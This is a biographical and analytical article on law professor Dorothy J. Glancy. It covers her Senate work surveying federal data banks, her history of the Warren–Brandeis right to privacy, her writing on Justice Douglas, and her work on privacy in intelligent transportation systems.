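# Dorothy J. Glancy, scholar of privacy and transportation law

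## Education, Senate work and career at Santa Clara

Dorothy J. Glancy is an American law professor who writes about privacy and, since the mid-1990s, chiefly about privacy on the road. She has taught at Santa Clara University School of Law, in Silicon Valley, since 1975. In 1979 she published a history of how two Boston lawyers came up with a legal right to privacy in 1890, and in 2012 she published an article on how self-driving cars would affect that right. A conference biography from Arizona State University's law school calls the 2012 article "seminal", a word conference organizers use freely. The article did come out early, while driverless cars were still prototypes, and Glancy had been studying what governments and companies record about people since the Nixon years.

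Glancy earned a B.A. from Wellesley College in 1967 and a law degree from Harvard in 1970, according to the author's note to her *The Invention of the Right to Privacy* (1979). At Harvard she was a founding member of the Women's Law Association, and in 1970 the law school's bulletin published her article "Women in Law, the Dependable Ones". She then went around the world on a Stevens Traveling Fellowship to interview women political leaders, according to her faculty page, Santa Clara University School of Law's *Dorothy J. Glancy*. In 1974 she produced a seven-country survey of women's roles in rural development for the Agency for International Development, the US foreign-aid agency, and in the 1980s she reviewed books on women lawyers and wrote about women and the Constitution. By the time of the survey she had also practiced law in Washington and gone to work for the Senate.

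### Counsel to the Senate subcommittee

Glancy was counsel to the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights during the investigations into the 1972 Watergate break-in at Democratic Party offices and the Nixon White House's attempt to cover it up. Senator Sam Ervin of North Carolina chaired the subcommittee, as well as the separate select committee that held the televised Watergate hearings. Glancy's subcommittee was investigating what files the federal government kept on its citizens.

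Nobody in Congress knew how many files federal agencies kept on individuals. In his preface to the Senate Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights' *Federal Data Banks and Constitutional Rights* (1974), Senator Sam Ervin recalled that his staff had learned about such files mostly by luck. Someone mailed them, in an unmarked envelope, a memorandum in which the Secret Service requested information on people who made anti-government remarks. A blacklist came to light after scientists noticed that well-qualified colleagues never got onto government advisory boards. A magazine exposed the Army's computer system for political surveillance. Ervin decided that a proper count had to come before any legislation, and in January 1970 the staff began sending questionnaires to agencies, eventually reaching 54. They asked what each file contained, which law authorized it, whether the people in it knew, whether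 they could see and correct their records, who else had access, and how the agency kept the data secure. The last answers arrived in the spring of 1974.

The agencies acknowledged 858 data banks. The staff could find the number of records for 765 of these, which held more than 1.2 billion in total. The great majority of the systems were already on computers. For the detailed questions, the staff used only 544 data banks, because the Army had sent hundreds of nearly identical responses and a sample of those was enough. In the table below, the percentages on statutes are shares of all 544, and the 18% includes some data banks whose agencies did not answer that question. The other percentages exclude responses that gave no information.

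| Question to the agencies | Answers |
| --- | --- |
| Does a statute authorize the file? | 16% cited one that did so expressly; 18% cited no statute at all; the rest relied on derived or implied authority |
| Do people know they are in it? | 42% gave no notice; 27% expected people to work it out; 30% told them |
| Can they see their records? | 53% showed people the whole file; 14% showed part; about a third showed nothing |
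| Can other agencies get at it? | Just over 60% allowed some access |

The staff thought at least 29 of the data banks looked like blacklists, files for collecting derogatory information on people an agency had singled out. One of them was the Department of Transportation's National Driver Register, even though it was one of the few files that Congress had explicitly ordered an agency to keep.

These numbers come from the agencies' own answers to a voluntary survey, and the staff thought them too low. The Departments of Commerce, Defense and Justice did not consider a person's social security number, salary or history of drug addiction "personal" information, so nobody can tell how many files they left out. The Interior Department refused to describe its files. The General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's purchasing and property, reported two programs while it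 was quietly preparing FEDNET, a giant computer network that would have pooled many agencies' data processing. The figure of 858 is therefore a minimum. The staff also admitted that more agencies notified people and let them see their files than it had expected, and that outsiders had a harder time getting at the records than it had feared. The finding about notification is weaker than it sounds, since it counts the agencies that left people to guess.

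According to Ervin, Marcia MacNaughton, a longtime member of the staff, conceived and prepared the survey. Glancy continued and completed it, and to her "fell the task of analyzing and collating the many responses", which run to thousands of pages. The staff drew the historical introduction from a report by Eileen Bartscher of the Congressional Research Service. It defines privacy as a person's capacity to determine what information about him or her others will collect and pass on. Whoever chose the wording, this definition is very close to the idea that Glancy found five years later in the lawyers of 1890. Among his remedies, Ervin wanted agencies to build privacy safeguards into computer systems during development instead of adding them afterward, an approach now called privacy by design.

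Glancy's publication list includes two more staff studies from 1974. One concerned the Special Service Staff, a secret unit of the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency. The agency had left the unit out of its first answers to the data-bank survey. The subcommittee heard about the unit from other sources, extracted some details, and listed its files among the blacklists. In December 1974 the subcommittee published *Political Intelligence in the Internal Revenue Service*, which used documents to analyze the unit.

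The Church Committee, a later Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, also examined the unit in *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976). It found that the Internal Revenue Service had set up the unit in 1969, after members of Congress and the White House complained that the agency was doing too little about activist groups. The unit targeted 8,000 people and 3,000 groups, using lists that came partly from the FBI, and reviewed their taxes without specific evidence that they had broken any tax law. Its list included the Ford Foundation and fifty branches of the National Urban League, a civil rights organization. The tax commissioner, Donald Alexander, abolished the unit in 1973. In *Stealth and Taxes*, TIME took some credit for this because the unit closed three days after the magazine's reporters had disclosed what it was doing.

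The other study, *Individual Rights and the Federal Role in Behavior Modification* (1974), came out in November and runs to 651 pages. It examined government-backed programs for changing how people behave. The staff were concerned about whether the rules protected research subjects, and whether the federal government should take part at all in work that might change what individual freedom means. According to the abstract from NCJRS (1974), the Justice Department's reference service, the staff found the government heavily involved. Several departments funded or took part in such research without effective review or standards for who could participate, and hardly anyone had tried to resolve the questions about freedom and privacy that the methods raised.

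The subcommittee published both studies as the work of its staff. Glancy lists them as hers, but how much of either she wrote is unknown.

### Where American privacy law comes from

The United States has no single privacy code. A person who objects to being watched or recorded must base the objection on tort law, the Constitution or a statute, and Glancy shifts among the three in her later arguments with little notice to the reader.

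A tort is a civil wrong, such as assault or negligence, for which the injured person can sue, usually for money. Judges developed most of this law case by case, as part of the common law, and privacy was a late addition. Thomas Cooley, a judge, wrote of a right "to be let alone" in an 1879 treatise. In 1890, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, the two Boston lawyers in Glancy's history, argued that people should be able to sue over prying by newspapers and photographers. Tort law mainly provides remedies against private parties, such as a newspaper, an employer or a neighbor.

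The Constitution mostly restrains the government. It does not contain the word "privacy", as the subcommittee's staff pointed out in 1974, but several of its amendments protect parts of what people mean by the word. The First Amendment protects speech, religion and association. The Fourth Amendment, the most relevant here, forbids unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. A driver can invoke it if the police search a car without good grounds, but not if the company that made the car copies the driver's data for its own purposes.

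Statutes can bind both government and business, but each covers only the people and data it names. A federal act of 1968 made it a crime to intercept telephone calls, with exceptions for officers with a court order, telephone company staff doing their jobs, and calls where one party consents. The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers credit files. Glancy's subcommittee contributed to the Privacy Act, the best-known statute on government records. In the Congressional Record's *Notice of Joint Legislative Hearings on Privacy and Government Information Systems*, Ervin announced three days of hearings in June 1974 before his own subcommittee and another Senate panel, and Congress passed the act at the end of that year. The act does not regulate private companies' records. It requires federal agencies to publish descriptions of their files on individuals and, with exceptions, lets people see and correct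 their own records, both of which Ervin had asked for in his preface.

Legal protection therefore depends on who seeks the information and how they got it. Tracking a person's car may raise a constitutional question if the police do it, or a tort claim if a neighbor does. If a business stored the person's route and no statute covers that business, there may be no legal question.

### Santa Clara, property law and the courts

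Glancy joined the Santa Clara faculty in 1975 and has remained on it since, apart from two short periods elsewhere. In 1979, while still an associate professor at Santa Clara, she was a visiting professor at the University of Arizona, whose law review published her history of the right to privacy that year. She also returned to Washington for a time as assistant general counsel at the Department of Agriculture, which had been one of the 54 agencies in the survey. Santa Clara gives no dates for that post.

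Santa Clara University School of Law lists Glancy's fields as property, intellectual property, administrative law, natural resources and land use, plus a seminar in privacy. Much of her writing does not concern personal information. In 1992 she published a long article on the preservation of Rockefeller Center in New York, and in 1998 she wrote sixty pages on how co-owners of oil and gas rights in Texas can divide them. She also wrote about zoning and California's environmental procedures, and around 1980 she explained American trade-secret law to European readers.

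Her work as an adviser to the *Restatement (Third) of Property: Servitudes* best shows her standing in property law. A Restatement summarizes court decisions in a field as numbered rules with comments and examples. Restatements are produced by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practicing lawyers and professors. Normally a professor drafts the text and a group of advisers critiques it before the institute's members vote. Restatements are not binding law, but judges often follow them because they would otherwise have to reconcile many scattered cases themselves.

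Glancy argued in a 1992 newsletter that reform of servitude law was good for conservation easements. Servitudes are rights and duties that stay with land when it changes hands, such as a neighbor's right to cross it. A conservation easement is a servitude in the form of a promise never to build on the land, made to protect nature or scenery. Her publication list also includes a 1998 preliminary draft on joint ownership for the same Restatement series.

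This work is more closely related to privacy than it looks. Warren and Brandeis had almost no privacy cases to draw on, and by Glancy's account they built their new right from the law of contracts, property, trusts, copyright, trade secrets and torts. Glancy taught or wrote about several of those subjects.

Glancy chaired the Association of American Law Schools' sections on property law, environmental law, and defamation and privacy. She also sat on the council of the American Bar Association's section for natural resources. She is a life member of the American Law Institute, a fellow of the American Bar Foundation, and a research fellow of the Gruter Institute, which studies law and behavior. She belongs to the bars of California and the District of Columbia.

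She served on the Court Technology Advisory Committee of California's Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, and co-chaired the committee's subcommittee on e-business, according to a second conference biography from ASU College of Law. She also advised a federal scientific working group on speaker recognition, the identification of people by their voices, and held a professional certificate in information privacy, according to the same biography. Alongside this work, she did research and consulting for transportation agencies, beginning in the 1990s.

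Whether Glancy has retired is a little unclear. The law school files her page under its emeriti, or retired professors, but the page gives her title as Professor of Law. An undated Santa Clara University directory, *Law School*, also lists her as Professor of Law, among colleagues who are still teaching. Neither gives a retirement date. The latest publication on her page is a chapter, "The Once and Future Driverless Car", marked as forthcoming in 2020, so the school has probably not revised the page much since then.

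## The right to privacy as control over one's own personality

By the late 1970s American judges were using the phrase "right to privacy" in cases about newspaper gossip, police searches, contraception and abortion. In 1976 Justice William Rehnquist complained that the Supreme Court's privacy decisions defied "categorical description". Glancy opened *The Invention of the Right to Privacy* with that complaint. She thought Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis had written such a description in 1890, and that lawyers might clear up the confusion by going back to it.

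Glancy reads Warren and Brandeis as giving each person the right to decide whether to share information about his or her private life. Their reason was that what others know about a person has a psychological effect on how that person sees himself or herself, so publicity can damage someone's "estimate of himself" even if every reader still thinks well of him. They called what was at risk the "inviolate personality", which a person protects by controlling the information that reflects it.

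### Why they wrote

Warren and Brandeis had been classmates at Harvard Law School and then law partners for ten years. Warren was the son of a rich paper manufacturer and had married a senator's daughter. Brandeis, whose parents were Jewish immigrants from Bohemia, had come from Louisville with little money. William Prosser, the leading American writer on torts, traced their article to press coverage of the wedding of Warren's daughter. Glancy points out in a footnote that Warren had been married for only seven years in 1890, so any daughter would have been a small child, and she concludes that Prosser imagined the episode.

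Her account starts from letters of 1905, in which Warren and Brandeis agreed that the idea had been Warren's and that he hated intrusions on social life. She writes that the immediate cause was "apparently" his annoyance at finding his family's home life in the society pages of papers such as the *Saturday Evening Gazette*. For this she cites a biography of Brandeis but no issue of the newspaper, so her version is better than Prosser's but not secure. She also suspects humbler motives. The partners probably wanted to publicize their firm, and Brandeis had helped found the *Harvard Law Review*, which needed lively articles.

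Warren and Brandeis were also writing at a time of crowded cities, telephones, sound recorders and cheap portable cameras. Five months before their article appeared, the newspaper editor E. L. Godkin had complained in *Scribner's Magazine* that the press was turning gossip into merchandise. Brandeis later denied that Godkin had prompted the article, though Glancy finds clear echoes of him in it. Godkin thought the horsewhip a somewhat fitting remedy, but the only one he seriously proposed was shaming the editors, whereas Warren and Brandeis proposed a lawsuit.

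### One principle, and its place under the right to life

Warren and Brandeis needed to persuade judges that the new right was already law. Judges had decided the old cases under separate doctrines, such as property or breach of trust, but Warren and Brandeis argued that these doctrines did not really explain the results. In 1849, for example, an English court had blocked the publication of etchings that Queen Victoria and Prince Albert had made for their family and friends. The trial judge treated the etchings as property. But property owners normally complain that someone has taken their property or copied it for profit, and here the objection was to any publication at all. Warren and Brandeis said the underlying principle was inviolate personality. A judge who accepted that could protect people from gossip columns and hidden cameras just by applying an existing rule to new facts.

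Glancy means the word "invention" in her title as praise. She writes that Warren and Brandeis claimed to have invented only a theory that brought the common element of the old cases into focus.

Warren and Brandeis then had to say what kind of right privacy was. On its first page, *The Right to Privacy* (1890) describes how the old rights to life, liberty and property had each broadened. The right to life had once protected people only from battery, but now meant the right to enjoy life, which included the right to be let alone. Liberty now secured civil privileges, and property covered intangible as well as tangible possessions. In Glancy's diagram of the result, privacy is part of the right to be let alone, which is part of the right to life, and it lies outside both liberty and property. She points out that the Supreme Court had placed privacy under liberty in its 1973 abortion decision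 and apparently under property in a 1977 case, in which a "human cannonball" objected to a television station's broadcast of his act.

The placement mattered in 1890 because judges were using liberty and property to strike down economic regulation. New York's highest court had thrown out a ban on making cigars in tenements, ruling that it interfered with the cigar-maker's use of his property and labor. Glancy argues that Warren and Brandeis deliberately avoided this line of reasoning. The individual they described had feelings and thoughts to protect, and was closer to Emerson's self-reliant man than to Adam Smith's trader. She infers their motive from their wording and from their commercial law practice, which would have made them familiar with such rulings. The inference is plausible, though the wording alone is also consistent with their simply wanting a tidy scheme.

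### The gap that libel law left

Victims of true gossip once had a legal remedy. The English jurist William Blackstone explained in the 1760s that truth was no defense to criminal libel, because the crime lay in provoking the victim to revenge. American state courts followed this rule well into the nineteenth century. In 1804 the New York judge James Kent wanted to let defendants use truth as evidence in cases about public matters, but not as an excuse for "exposing to the public eye one's personal defects or misfortunes". The novelist James Fenimore Cooper used libel law against newspapers in the 1830s and 1840s.

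State by state, truth then became a complete defense in both criminal and civil cases. Massachusetts's high court read the state's statute this way in 1878, the year Brandeis and Warren finished law school. The change helped the press and political argument, but a newspaper that had to pay for printing a lie about someone could now print a painful truth about that person's private life without paying. Glancy argues that Warren and Brandeis designed the right to privacy to fill this gap.

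Warren and Brandeis did not want to bring the old crime back. Libel law protects reputation, which exists in other people's minds, while privacy protects a person's own feelings and self-image. In their example, a newspaper reports that a man has a speech impediment. If he is modest and retiring, the report violates his right to privacy. If he is running for Congress, the paper may print the fact and comment on it, since he has asked the public to judge whether he is fit for a job that involves speaking. The fact is equally true in both cases and may hurt both men equally, but the men have taken up different positions, so Warren and Brandeis wanted a rule with "elasticity". They added that even a politician may keep some things to himself.

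### Solitude, secrecy and freedom

In Glancy's reading of Warren and Brandeis, privacy usually means being with the people one has chosen and no others. It differs from solitude, which is being alone whether or not one wants to be. Thoreau got his privacy by going to live at Walden Pond, but Warren and Brandeis wanted people to have it in the middle of Boston, without giving up society.

Privacy differs from secrecy for a similar reason. In one of their examples, a man mentions in a letter to his son that he did not dine with his wife on a certain day. The son knows this, and presumably the wife does too, but writing to his son does not mean the man has agreed to make it public. He loses his right over a fact only when he publishes it or consents to its publication.

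Glancy then applies the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between freedom from interference and freedom to direct one's own life. The right to privacy is a freedom of the first kind, since it keeps reporters and photographers out, but Warren and Brandeis valued it for the sake of the second. People who decide what others learn about them can choose friends, hold odd opinions and develop a character without performing for an audience. The word "control" therefore suits her account better than "concealment", since someone who shares everything by choice has exercised the right as fully as a recluse.

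Glancy admits that the reasoning is circular. It holds that people deserve control over personal information because such control is part of being an individual, and that the law should enforce it so that they can be individuals. Neither article offers much independent evidence that publishing true information about people injures their personality. Glancy mostly cites novelists and essayists, especially Henry James.

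### The press, and the government

Warren and Brandeis were asking courts to make newspapers pay damages for printing the truth, and they never discussed freedom of the press. They did accept that their proposed right should not cover matters "of public or general interest", or statements privileged under libel law, such as those made in court or in a legislature. Nobody could sue over spoken gossip unless it caused special damage, a limit they accepted for the sake of free speech. They expected judges to act only against flagrant breaches of decency. Within those limits liability was strict, and the victim did not have to prove any financial loss.

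Glancy observes that the public-interest exception gives newspapers some protection, and modern courts recognize a similar privilege for newsworthy facts. But the exception also leaves a judge or jury to decide what the public may properly want to know. Worse, Warren and Brandeis wanted injunctions in some cases, which would stop a story before it appeared. Even Blackstone's narrow idea of press freedom, which let the state punish a printer afterward, ruled that out. Glancy discusses all this only in two footnotes, although it is the most serious objection to the right she describes.

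Glancy devotes a section of her article to privacy from the government. Warren and Brandeis wrote little about officials because they thought the law already restrained them. Alexander Hamilton had argued that the Constitution did not need to forbid invasions of individual rights, since it gave the government no power to commit them. Later writers, notably Thomas Cooley, relied on particular amendments instead. In *Boyd v. United States* (1886), the Supreme Court struck down a law forcing people in customs disputes to produce their private papers, holding that the Fourth and Fifth Amendments protected "the privacies of life". Warren and Brandeis reasoned that if the law protected people's privacy from officials, it should also protect it from the merely curious. Brandeis worked out the right against government only in 1928, as a dissenting justice in a wiretapping case. Glancy argues that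 by then the right had applied against both government and private parties for almost forty years. The protection from government that the two men took for granted has proved less reliable than the protection from private parties, since the Supreme Court said in 1976 that *Boyd* had not stood the test of time.

Susan Gallagher, who edited a digital edition of the 1890 article, argues in *A Man's Home* that Warren and Brandeis wanted the state to intervene, so that men would no longer have to avenge insults themselves and the threat of lawsuits would make the press censor itself. She denies that the article had anything to do with limited government. She traces it to the Victorian cult of the home, reads it as a response to the women's movement, and thinks it served social conformity more than individual freedom. As further evidence, she cites Brandeis's 1908 brief in *Muller v. Oregon*, which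 defended special labor rules for women by appealing to their role as mothers.

The brief came eighteen years later and is weak evidence for what he thought in 1890. Glancy also has the better case on class. Godkin believed that privacy meant less to someone who had always lived in a boardinghouse, whereas Warren and Brandeis claimed the right for "all persons," whatever their station. But Gallagher has a point about conformity. The right Warren and Brandeis describe covers only what people may "properly" prefer to keep private, and courts are to measure breaches by the community's standards of decency and propriety. A person with unusual ideas about what is private therefore gets less control than Glancy's summary suggests.

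### An actress in tights

The first living person mentioned in the 1890 article is Marion Manola, a comic-opera star. That June, a theater manager had a photographer take a flash picture of her in tights on a Broadway stage after she had refused to pose for one. She did not mind appearing in tights and had sat for studio portraits in them, but did not want her nine-year-old daughter to see such pictures on sale. She got an injunction, and no one appeared to oppose it.

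In *Privacy and the Other Miss M*, Glancy (1990) uses the case to revise her earlier account. In 1979 she had stressed that Warren and Brandeis kept privacy apart from property. Now she finds a "proprietary side" in their argument, a right to control the commercial use of one's image, alongside the right to protect one's feelings. Both rights belong to inviolate personality. Warren and Brandeis's text supports both readings, because they reject property as the basis of the right in one passage and stretch the word "property" to include personality in another.

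Early judges found this hard to follow. In 1902 New York's highest court rejected the right because a Miss Roberson, who had sued over the use of her picture to advertise flour, had shown no injury to property. Georgia's supreme court accepted it in 1905 for an artist named Pavesich, whose picture an insurance company had used in an advertisement. The court discussed Manola's case, but it also had grounds of its own. Allen (2012), in *Natural Law, Slavery, and the Right to Privacy Tort*, points to the judges' appeals to natural law and to an aversion to slavery.

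Glancy compares Manola with the singer Bette Midler, who refused to sing for a car commercial and then heard her former backup singer imitating her in it. In 1988 a federal appeals court let Midler sue for the taking of a property right in her voice, and a jury awarded her $400,000 as its market value, even though she had refused to sell it. Manola got what she wanted, because her injunction kept the picture from appearing.

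### Justice Douglas and privacy against the state

William O. Douglas took Brandeis's seat on the Supreme Court in 1939, after years of visiting him about once a week. Glancy (1981) describes in *Getting Government Off the Backs of People* how Douglas changed Brandeis's idea of privacy. Douglas's right of privacy applied only against government. He derived it from several amendments, most famously in *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), which struck down a state ban on contraceptives. He wrote that specific guarantees in the Bill of Rights have "penumbras" that together create zones of privacy. Garrow (2001) notes in *Privacy and the American Constitution* that only a bare majority of five justices supported the opinion.

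By 1973 Douglas had sorted the right into three tiers. The first, control over one's own mind, tastes and expression, was absolute. The second covered choices about marriage, contraception and children, and the third covered bodily freedom, including the freedom to "walk, stroll, or loaf". Glancy pictures circles around a person, with protection weakening outward from conscience to the body, the family, the home and the open world. But Douglas required the state to show a compelling interest before it limited either of the lower two tiers, so the weakening appears mainly in how he decided cases. He saw no privacy in smoke that an inspector could observe over a factory. He would have required a warrant before welfare inspectors entered a mother's home, and he thought bank customers could expect privacy in records that the bank held, an issue that also arises with data from cars.

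Critics accused Douglas of inconsistency because he championed both privacy and an almost unlimited press. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin called this "a kind of theoretical schizophrenia". Glancy answers that Douglas had a single theory, that government must leave people alone. Under this theory, courts are part of the government, so they may not punish a newspaper for what it prints by awarding damages. Douglas would have denied damages even to a family whose father had died in a bridge disaster and who were the subject of a distorted newspaper feature. Glancy's defense is logically sound, but it also means that Douglas, who took Brandeis's seat on the Supreme Court, would have rejected the kind of privacy lawsuit that Brandeis invented.

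Glancy returned to the argument in "Douglas's Right of Privacy: A Reply to His Critics", a chapter in Wasby's collection *He Shall Not Pass This Way Again* (1990). She also wrote the entries on Douglas in two biographical reference works, which Santa Clara University School of Law dates to 1994 and 2006.

Glancy hoped the 1890 concept would bring order to privacy law, but it has not. Gormley, a law professor who surveyed the field after the article's centenary, counted five kinds of legal privacy and thought the search for one simple definition was misguided, because each kind had grown out of a different historical shock. Glancy's work on Douglas tends to support him, since Douglas and Brandeis used nearly the same phrase for rights with different targets. Her 1979 article is still used as history. A law course called Regulating Online Conduct assigns its first eight pages on the Fall 2026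 reading list, as it did in 2018. Those pages contain the definition, the diagram of rights and the correction of Prosser. They end as she turns to the newspapers, before the history of libel and the section on government.

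## Privacy on the road and advice to transportation bodies

Glancy came to study roads through a federal grant. In 1991 Congress set up a program to add computers, sensors and radio links to highways and vehicles, the technologies now called intelligent transportation systems. The act that created the program listed privacy among the "nontechnical constraints" on them. The Federal Highway Administration, part of the US Department of Transportation, paid for research at Santa Clara into which privacy laws would apply. Glancy directed the project, which ended in March 1995 after six quarters. It produced a volume of legal research reports, an article by Glancy and a symposium, whose papers appeared in volume 11, issue 1 of the *Santa Clara High Technology Law Journal* (1995). One paper, by the philosopher Jeffrey Reiman, compared smart highways to the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for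 a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching.

The subject suited a historian of privacy better than it might seem. Warren and Brandeis had worried about strangers with portable cameras. Glancy (1995), in *Privacy and Intelligent Transportation Technology*, described equipment that would let agencies and companies record people's travels without asking. The federal plan contained 29 services, and these were among the technologies that worried her:

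| Technology | Data it produces | Possible consequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring of trucks and buses | Location, speed, weight, emissions, signs of weaving or drifting | A record of much of the driver's working life, including fatigue |
| Route guidance | Continuous location, speed and destination | A travel history, and predictions of future trips |
| Electronic tolls and fares | Which tag or card passed which point, and when | Tracking across roads, parking and transit if one card pays for everything |
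| Sensors inside the car | Seat and seatbelt readings, condition of the vehicle | Advertising aimed at the occupants; automatic reports to the police |
| Automated highways | The destination the driver has entered | Loss of control over the car |

In her example for the seat sensors, the car detects a small child, which prompts a message from a cartoon dinosaur advertising yogurt cones at the next exit.

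Between February and September 1994, Glancy talked informally with people interested in these systems and ranked their worries. Nearly everyone's first reaction was that the technology "sounds interesting, but creepy". People worried most about secret tracking, followed by complete records of where they had been. They knew that a trip to the supermarket was no secret, but they disliked the idea that someone might combine all their trips into a profile without asking them. People over forty tended to fear the government and mentioned Watergate, while younger people worried more about companies. Glancy did not present this as a scientific survey, and the people she talked with were probably not typical drivers, since they were interested in highway technology and willing to discuss it with a privacy lawyer.

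Two of the ten worries on Glancy's list had little to do with information. People feared that a system could keep a car off the highway or take over the driving. Glancy counted both as threats to privacy, which stretches the concept. In 1979 she had stressed that Warren and Brandeis distinguished privacy from liberty, and a driver who loses control of the car loses some liberty even if nobody learns anything about him. She returned to this kind of privacy when she wrote about self-driving cars.

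A traffic engineer suggested a chart that would sort the systems as clearly legal, clearly illegal or unclear. Glancy found that most were unclear. Federal courts had mostly allowed the police to track cars electronically, but some state courts had not. Every state had an open-records law, and none clearly exempted travel data, so a stranger might simply request a public agency's file on someone's trips.

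Glancy proposed a combination of technical, industry and legal safeguards. Her most detailed technical example is a toll device with a random, frequently changing number. Roadside equipment deducts the toll, but only the driver's device keeps a record of the trip, so the agency has nothing to disclose. The devices would cost more, but the central system would cost less. She did not want to remove identity from every system, because she thought this would be dehumanizing and would make some useful services impossible.

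She welcomed voluntary industry standards, but thought the public would also want laws to make sure operators followed them. Under the laws she suggested, operators would have to explain in advance what they collected and why, let people see their records, and destroy the records after a short fixed period. They could not compile travel profiles without consent. The police would need a warrant based on probable cause. She did not think even all these measures together would protect privacy perfectly.

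### Can a driver in public view expect privacy?

Some participants at the symposium had argued that recording what people do in public infringes no recognized right. Glancy (2004) took up that argument in the 82-page *Privacy on the Open Road*.

The argument is strong. Anyone may stand beside a road and watch the cars. Drivers have chosen to go out in public, license plates are meant to be read, and an officer following a car sees nothing that a passer-by could not. It is not obvious why a machine should be forbidden to watch the cars too.

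The Supreme Court had given this view considerable support. In *Carroll v. United States* (1925), a Prohibition case, the Court let officers search a car for liquor without a warrant if they had probable cause, because the car could be driven away before they got one. *Katz v. United States* (1967) was more promising for drivers. FBI agents had attached a listening device to a public phone booth, and the Court ruled that the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places". It does not protect what people knowingly expose to the public, but it may protect what they try to keep private, even in a public area. A concurring opinion in *Katz* set out the test of a reasonable expectation of privacy, which requires that the person actually expect privacy and that society accept that expectation as reasonable.

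In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers had hidden a beeper, a small radio transmitter, in a drum of chloroform and followed the car carrying it to a cabin. Justice Rehnquist wrote that a person driving on public roads "has no reasonable expectation of privacy in his movements". The beeper had only helped officers learn what they could have seen for themselves. A year later the Court ruled that the police conduct a search when they use a beeper to find out what is inside a home. In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the Court ruled against roadblocks where the police stopped cars to look for drugs, holding that they could not stop drivers without suspicion when their main purpose was ordinary crime control.

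Glancy argues that drivers can expect some privacy, though at the outer limits of what the law protects. Courts seldom find their expectations reasonable, "but rarely does not mean never". She notes that people floss, kiss, undress and pick their noses in their cars as if nobody could see in. This may only show that they do not care what strangers see. She also cites *Illinois v. Lidster* (2004), in which all the justices agreed that stopping a car at a checkpoint is a seizure. That case helps her less than she suggests, because the Court upheld the checkpoint, which the police had set up to find witnesses to a fatal accident. *Edmond* and *Lidster* both concern stopping cars, and neither prevents the police from recording passing ones.

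Glancy's stronger argument is that technology has weakened the practical limits on surveillance. Tailing someone can take several people, and a target who notices will usually escape or confront them, so the police could follow very few people. Cameras, toll-tag readers and satellite receivers are hard to notice and can cover nearly everyone. Operators store the results in searchable form and may keep them indefinitely, since deleting data often costs more than storing it. Rules that allowed a little surveillance when it required teams of officers therefore allow far more when machines do the work. In 2001 the Supreme Court barred the police from pointing a heat scanner at a house without a warrant, so as not to leave the homeowner "at the mercy of advancing technology". Glancy wanted the same concern for people on roads. But that ruling depended on the special protection of the home, and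 in 2004 no Supreme Court decision protected a record of someone's public movements. The justices came closer in 2012 with *United States v. Jones*, about a GPS tracker on a suspect's car.

Glancy called those who watch drivers Big Brother (police and intelligence agencies), Big Sister (transportation authorities) and little brothers, such as insurers, advertisers and carmakers. The Fourth Amendment does not restrain the little brothers, so drivers need other laws to protect them. California had passed one in 2003 on event data recorders, or "black boxes", which store a car's speed, seatbelt use and other readings from the seconds before its airbags deploy. About forty million American vehicles already had a recorder, usually without their drivers' knowledge. The California law made the data the car owner's property and required anyone else who wanted it to get the owner's consent or a subpoena.

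She returned to these recorders in 2009 with "Retrieving Black Box Evidence From Vehicles", an article on the uses and abuses of their data in criminal trials. It appeared in *The Champion*, the magazine of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers.

### Consulting and committee work

Glancy advised some of the people who built roadway surveillance while she was writing about it. Most of the evidence for her advising comes from short professional biographies, which rarely explain what she did.

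She was a consultant to the Metropolitan Transportation Commission, the San Francisco Bay Area's regional transportation agency. According to her ASU College of Law biography, she assisted with the design and operation of a system that collects traffic information from FasTrak toll tags. Each tag answers a radio signal with its own number. Readers along the highway, away from any toll booth, detect that number at successive points, and the time between readings shows how fast traffic is moving. The readings also show where the tag is, and the agency that issued it normally knows whose it is. Glancy's 2004 article mentions the commission's readers while explaining how someone could follow a tagged vehicle. The biography does not date her work on the system or describe the protections she recommended. One common protection, according to the Center for Automotive Research's *Ethics of Government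 Use of Data Collected via Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2017), is to encrypt the tag number at the point of collection and discard it after a limited time, often 24 hours.

Glancy worked with the consulting firm Cambridge Systematics to help prepare the *Rural Interstate Corridor Communications Study*, a 2007 report to Congress on installing high-speed communications along rural interstate highways. Santa Clara University School of Law describes her as a consultant on legal and regulatory issues but does not identify the parts she worked on.

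She also served on the National Academies committee on the long-term stewardship of driver safety data from SHRP 2, a research program in which thousands of volunteers drove with cameras and sensors in their cars. The recordings show faces and routes, so researchers cannot simply publish them. The biographies mention her membership but not what she contributed to the committee's advice. She worked with the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators on licenses for drivers and vehicles.

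Her work on Vehicle Infrastructure Integration (VII), the Department of Transportation's program for a national vehicle radio network, is the most directly related to her writing. ASU says she "assisted in developing" it, and Santa Clara mentions work with the department on privacy policy. She also consulted for a consortium on vehicle safety communications. ASU calls it the Vehicle Safety Communications Consortium 3 but abbreviates the name as VIIC, which normally meant the VII Consortium, a separate group of carmakers, so it is unclear which of the two she advised.

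### The VII Privacy Policies Framework

In the VII plan, cars would broadcast their position and speed to nearby cars, to prevent collisions, and to roadside units serving traffic managers and toll agencies. They would use dedicated short-range communications (DSRC), a radio technology with very little delay, in a band of spectrum that the Federal Communications Commission had reserved for this in 1999. When the commission issued rules for the band in 2004, Glancy noticed that they did not mention privacy or security.

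The Department of Transportation brought carmakers and public officials together in a National VII Coalition. Between 2004 and 2007 a subcommittee drafted a privacy framework with advice from privacy groups and others, and the coalition's leaders adopted it unanimously. The February 16, 2007 version consists of nine principles and a set of limits on use.

Under the first principle, respect for privacy and personal information, organizations should use only anonymous information whenever possible. The next four are information purposes, acquisition, notice and fair information use. A toll agency that wants drivers' names, for example, should have a valid purpose, collect only what it needs for its current plans, tell drivers in advance, and keep to uses they would reasonably expect. Before using the names for anything else, it should tell the drivers and get their consent, which should be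 express if the consequences for them are serious. Under the sixth principle, information protection and retention, the agency should secure the data and delete it when the purpose ends. Openness requires it to explain its practices. Participation lets drivers see and correct their records, object to unfair uses and remain anonymous, but they should also protect their own privacy. Accountability requires someone at the agency to answer complaints.

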